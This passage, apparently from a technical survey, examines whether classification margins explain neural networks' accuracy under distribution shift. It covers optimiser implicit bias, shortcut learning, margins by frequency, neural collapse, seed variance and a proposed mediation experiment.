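Gradient descent and Adam produce different weights on the two-feature data from the previous section. The training examples lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is the stable feature. The gradient is always three times as large for the second weight as for the first, so gradient descent from zero produces weights along (1, 3). Adam evens out the two gradients and produces weights along (1, 1). The last row of the table gives the Euclidean margin of a new positive example whose spurious feature has changed sign and become weaker.

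| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Euclidean margin in training | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Max-norm margin in training | 3.33 | 4 |
| Margin on a test example at (1, −0.8) | −0.44 | 0.14 |

Both classifiers get every training example right, but only the one with the smaller Euclidean margin gets the test example right. The max-norm margin ranks the classifiers correctly here, but this depends on which feature changes. If the first feature had changed instead, giving a positive example at (−1.5, 1), gradient descent's classifier would be right and Adam's would be wrong.

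In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the divisor is nearly constant and Adam's steps become ordinary gradient steps, which eventually lead to the Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, Adam switches to ordinary gradient steps after a time proportional to (ln(1/ε))². The time the classifier needs to reach a larger Euclidean margin than any max-norm solution has grows like a power of 1/ε. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ multiplies the first time by about four but roughly squares the second.

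The classifier changes late because its weight vector is already long when the steps change, and a long vector has to move far to change direction. When Fan and Szepesvári trained classifiers on eight synthetic datasets with ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83 percent of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained after the steps had become almost pure gradient steps. They point out that the late change can improve or worsen accuracy on new examples, depending on the data, even though training accuracy is already perfect.

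Knowing that a developer used Adam is not enough to tell which margin training has enlarged, because the batch size also matters. The 2024 theorem assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier if it uses one example per step.

### Optimisers and shifted data

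Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results to networks whose output is multiplied by α^L when all the weights are multiplied by α. Gradient descent with momentum tends towards a large margin relative to the length of the weight vector, and Adam towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, tends towards a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. The theorems require smooth units, which excludes ordinary ReLU, and assume that the direction of the weights converges. They guarantee only that the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, which a network can satisfy without having the largest margin.

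All of these are output margins divided by a norm of the weights, not distances from an input to the boundary. The choice of norm can therefore bias comparisons between optimisers. Dividing by the length of the weight vector would tend to favour networks trained by gradient descent, which increases that ratio during training, while dividing by the largest weight would tend to favour networks trained with Adam.

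Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, tested how the optimiser affects accuracy on shifted data. They added a small coloured patch to MNIST digits, red for zeros and green for ones and twos, and trained a two-layer network to separate the zeros from the rest. On test images with the colours swapped, the network trained with Adam scored 86 percent and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6 percent. The network trained with Adam also generally had larger margins on the training images.

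Vasudeva and colleagues explain this result by the features the networks use, although it looks like evidence for the margin account. They analysed an artificial problem in which one feature separates the classes fairly well and a second feature improves on it. Gradient descent aligned every unit of the network with the first feature, which gave a straight boundary. A simplified Adam, which moves every weight by the same amount, also used the second feature, which gave a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. On the MNIST task, a linear model gave the same prediction as SGD's network on 95.5 percent of the test images and as Adam's on 84 percent.

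Adam did better in both the two-point example and the MNIST experiment because its classifier relied more on the stable feature. Margin size explains only the MNIST result, because Adam's network generally had larger margins there, but its classifier had a smaller Euclidean margin in the two-point example.

The optimiser also affects how a network uses what it has learned. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on a version of Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images in which the vehicle always matched the label and the digit matched it 95 percent of the time. On the worst group of test images, networks trained with SGD scored 0.8 percent and those trained with Adam scored 14.2 percent. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the scores to 71.0 and 84.7 percent, so both kinds of network had learned much more about vehicles than they had used in their original answers.

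Vasudeva and colleagues did not hold validation accuracy fixed, so these results don't separate the optimiser's effect from that of validation accuracy. On the artificial problem, for example, Adam's test accuracy was also 0.3 points higher on unshifted data.

### Which feature comes first

The order in which a network learns features can determine both its margins and its mistakes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case in which the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule. Each input is a list of ±1 values. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these values alone helps predict the label. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

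They trained a two-layer ReLU network with SGD and tracked the parts of each unit's weights that respond to the shortcut and to the correct rule. Both parts grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut gets a much larger head start because a single unit can use it directly. The network soon classifies by the shortcut alone, with an output margin of about +γ on examples that agree with the shortcut and −γ on the exceptions.

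What happens next depends on the size of γ. Under the logistic loss, each agreeing example affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^γ) and strengthens the shortcut, while each exception does so in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) and weakens it. The two effects balance when

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The balance is at a margin of 2.2 with 10 percent exceptions and 4.6 with 1 percent. At these margins the agreeing examples have little influence left, and the exceptions are few, so almost nothing pushes the network towards the correct rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on them goes to zero even when the network is trained on enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

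In this setting, large margins on most of the training data help cause the network to fail, because they stop learning before the network has found the stable feature. Under the margin account, large margins should instead protect against failure.

With more exceptions, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 input values and a large enough λ, several units began to learn the correct rule around step 500. Other units kept responding to the shortcut. For an idealised network with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time at which the correct rule overtakes the shortcut:

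ln(√γ / s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

where γ is the balance value above, s is the starting strength of the correct rule, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With s = 0.001, the formula gives 18 units of time for 10 percent exceptions and 84 for 1 percent.

The formula also suggests how random starting weights could make two networks with nearly equal validation accuracy perform very differently on new data. Suppose 1 percent of the examples are exceptions and the second network starts with a strength of only 0.0001. The correct rule then takes about 110 units of time to dominate, instead of 84. If training stops at 100, the correct rule dominates in the first network but not in the second. Their validation accuracy can differ by at most about one percentage point, because the two rules disagree only on the exceptions. On new data where the shortcut always points the wrong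 way, the first network could get nearly everything right and the second nearly everything wrong.

### Margins in different directions

The training data determine both how large a network's margins are and in which directions they are large. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured these margins in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* by searching for the smallest change to an input, within a chosen set of directions, that alters the network's answer.

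They first tried it on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried the label. The median distance to the network's boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 102 within three random directions perpendicular to it. The boundary lay almost entirely across the direction that separates the classes, and the network hardly responded to the others. A small margin in a direction therefore suggests that the network uses information there.

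For images, the directions were grouped by frequency, from low (gradual changes in brightness or colour across the image) to high (fine detail). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and much larger margins at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests that these networks also relied on fine detail.

To test whether the architecture caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins roughly swapped too. Other convolutional networks gave similar results. The new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one, so architecture had some influence, but the direction of the small margins mostly followed the data.

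*Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) studies a shift created by removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, which hardly changes how they look. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones, but networks trained on the filtered images did equally well on both sets and had very large margins at high frequencies.

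This is the best case for margins as an explanation, because the margin grew in the same directions in which the data shifted. But the overall input margin might not have revealed this growth, since it is the smallest margin over all directions and may lie at a low frequency. A developer would have to know what kind of shift to expect in order to choose the right directions to measure. The comparison also doesn't hold validation accuracy fixed, since one network scored 93.0 percent on the original images when trained on them and 89.7 percent when trained on filtered ones.

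Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a network trained on the original CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on filtered images for a few epochs with a small learning rate, and it also stopped responding to high frequencies. A margin pattern from pretraining may therefore not survive fine-tuning on data that no longer support it, although this is one network on one dataset. Adversarial training, which trains on images with small worst-case changes, enlarged an ImageNet network's margins most at high frequencies. The margins there were already much larger than the changes used in training, so the size of the changes alone doesn't explain the effect. For CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expect that adding high-frequency noise to the training images would work about as well as filtering but take much longer. They don't explain why networks use fine detail when they can do nearly as well without it.

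### After perfect training accuracy

If training continues after a network gets every training example right, its last layer often approaches a regular arrangement called neural collapse. The activations of the examples in each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out at equal angles around their common centre. The angles are 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten.

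Test accuracy often continues to improve slightly after training accuracy reaches 100%. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) connect this improvement to margins in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*. They prove that the smallest output margin between any two classes grows without limit as the training loss goes to zero, and they derive an error bound that falls as these margins grow. However, these margins are not normalised, so larger weights alone could explain their growth.

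Gao and colleagues' second result is a greater problem for margins as a predictor. Training runs can differ in which class ends up at which point and in how the whole arrangement is rotated. All these arrangements have the same angles, and the networks reached nearly the same training loss and 100 percent training accuracy, but their test accuracy differed considerably. Two fully collapsed networks with equally long weights have the same last-layer margins on every training example, so these margins can't explain any difference in test accuracy, which must come from how earlier layers place new examples.

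Real networks may stop well short of this state. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) found that after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a few examples still had much smaller margins than the rest. The distribution clearly flattened over time only in networks that used both batch normalisation and an L2 penalty on the weights. Regularisation can therefore make margins more similar across training examples.

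### Starting weights and random seeds

Banburski and colleagues also trained 100 networks of the same design to tell cars from birds, changing only the typical size of the random starting weights. Larger starting weights led to smaller normalised margins and more test errors. The average margin ranked the networks well. However, a developer could have ranked them by validation accuracy instead, because their accuracy on familiar data also differed.

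The starting weights also influenced which training examples ended up near the boundary. These examples changed from run to run, so a deep network's support vectors, unlike a linear SVM's, are not a fixed property of the dataset.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that margins can differ at equal accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each when it reached 99.4 percent test accuracy. The standard deviation of the final accuracies was 0.057 percentage points. For 100 test images per network, they then used a verification program that tries to prove that changing every pixel by up to ε cannot alter the network's prediction. If the proof succeeds and the prediction is correct, the input margin is at least ε, measured by the largest change to any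 pixel.

| ε | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

These large differences in share may reflect only modest differences in distance. The average share falls from 82 to 54 percent when ε rises by a sixth, to 0.007. If all of one network's certified distances were a sixth longer than a typical network's, its share at 0.007 would therefore be 82 percent instead of 54, a difference of about one standard deviation. Some of the variation may also come from the program, which stops after five minutes, so a failed proof does not always mean a small margin.

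The differences on MNIST did not come from the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the images in half, the share certified in one half correlated with the share certified in the other at 0.96 or higher across seeds. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points and the correlation was as low as 0.31. On that task, a network with large margins on one set of images might not have them on another, even without a shift.

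Le and Cao showed that models with the same validation accuracy can have different margins. They did not test the networks on shifted data, so their result does not show that the difference matters for OOD accuracy. The seed may not be the only cause of the difference. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy, so some networks probably trained longer than others, and longer training can itself enlarge margins.

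### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would change one cause at a time and check whether margins account for its effect on OOD accuracy. With the optimiser as the cause, it could go as follows:

1. Train many networks with SGD and many with Adam, using different seeds but the same data and architecture.
2. Keep the networks whose validation accuracy lies within a narrow range, such as 95 percent plus or minus 0.2 points.
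3. Measure their normalised margins on ID data, with a normaliser chosen in advance.
4. Measure their accuracy on several shifted datasets.
5. Split the optimiser's effect on OOD accuracy into a part that goes through the margins and a part that doesn't.

The last step is called mediation analysis. In its simplest form,

total effect = direct effect + (effect on the margin) × (effect of the margin on OOD accuracy).

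Suppose Adam raises accuracy at night by 10 points and the median margin by 0.5. Suppose also that, among networks trained with the same optimiser, accuracy is 4 points higher for each extra unit of margin. The margin then accounts for 0.5 × 4 = 2 of the 10 points, and the other 8 come from something else.

Even those 2 points could be misleading. A seed that finds the stable feature may produce both larger margins and higher OOD accuracy, so the feature's effect would look like an effect of the margin. No experiment can avoid this completely by changing the margin alone, because changing a network's input margins means moving its boundary. A stricter test is to produce the same margins in several ways, for example with another optimiser, longer training or a loss that rewards large margins. If margins determine OOD accuracy, networks with equal margins should have equal accuracy however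 they were trained. The two-point example already fails the simplest form of this test, because the classifier with the smaller Euclidean margin does better.

Holding validation accuracy fixed can introduce other differences between the networks. If Adam reaches 95 percent sooner than SGD, stopping both at 95 percent means they have trained for different lengths of time. If all the networks instead train equally long and the experimenter discards those whose accuracy isn't close to 95 percent, the remaining SGD networks may be ones that happened to train unusually well. Running the experiment both ways would show how much the choice affects the results.

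The number of runs needed depends on the shift. On the word-overlap part of HANS, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds. With 50 networks per optimiser, the difference between the two optimisers' mean accuracies would have a standard error of 2.4 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 10 points but not one of 2.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Several studies have done parts of it:

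| Study | What varied | Equal accuracy on familiar data | Margin measured | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues | Optimiser | No | Training margins, on MNIST | Yes |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Frequencies in the training images | No | Input margins by frequency | Yes |
| Banburski and colleagues | Size of starting weights | No | Normalised output margins | No |
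| Le and Cao | Seed | Yes | Lower bounds on input margins | No |

Nakai and colleagues' tests on PACS and VLCS also covered both margins and shifted data, but did not match the networks by validation accuracy. None of these studies includes a mediation analysis. The MNIST experiment with coloured patches comes closest, because it changes one cause and measures both the margins and the accuracy after a shift. A full mediation analysis would repeat it with many seeds at matched validation accuracy, then check whether SGD and Adam networks with equal margins are equally accurate when the colours are swapped.
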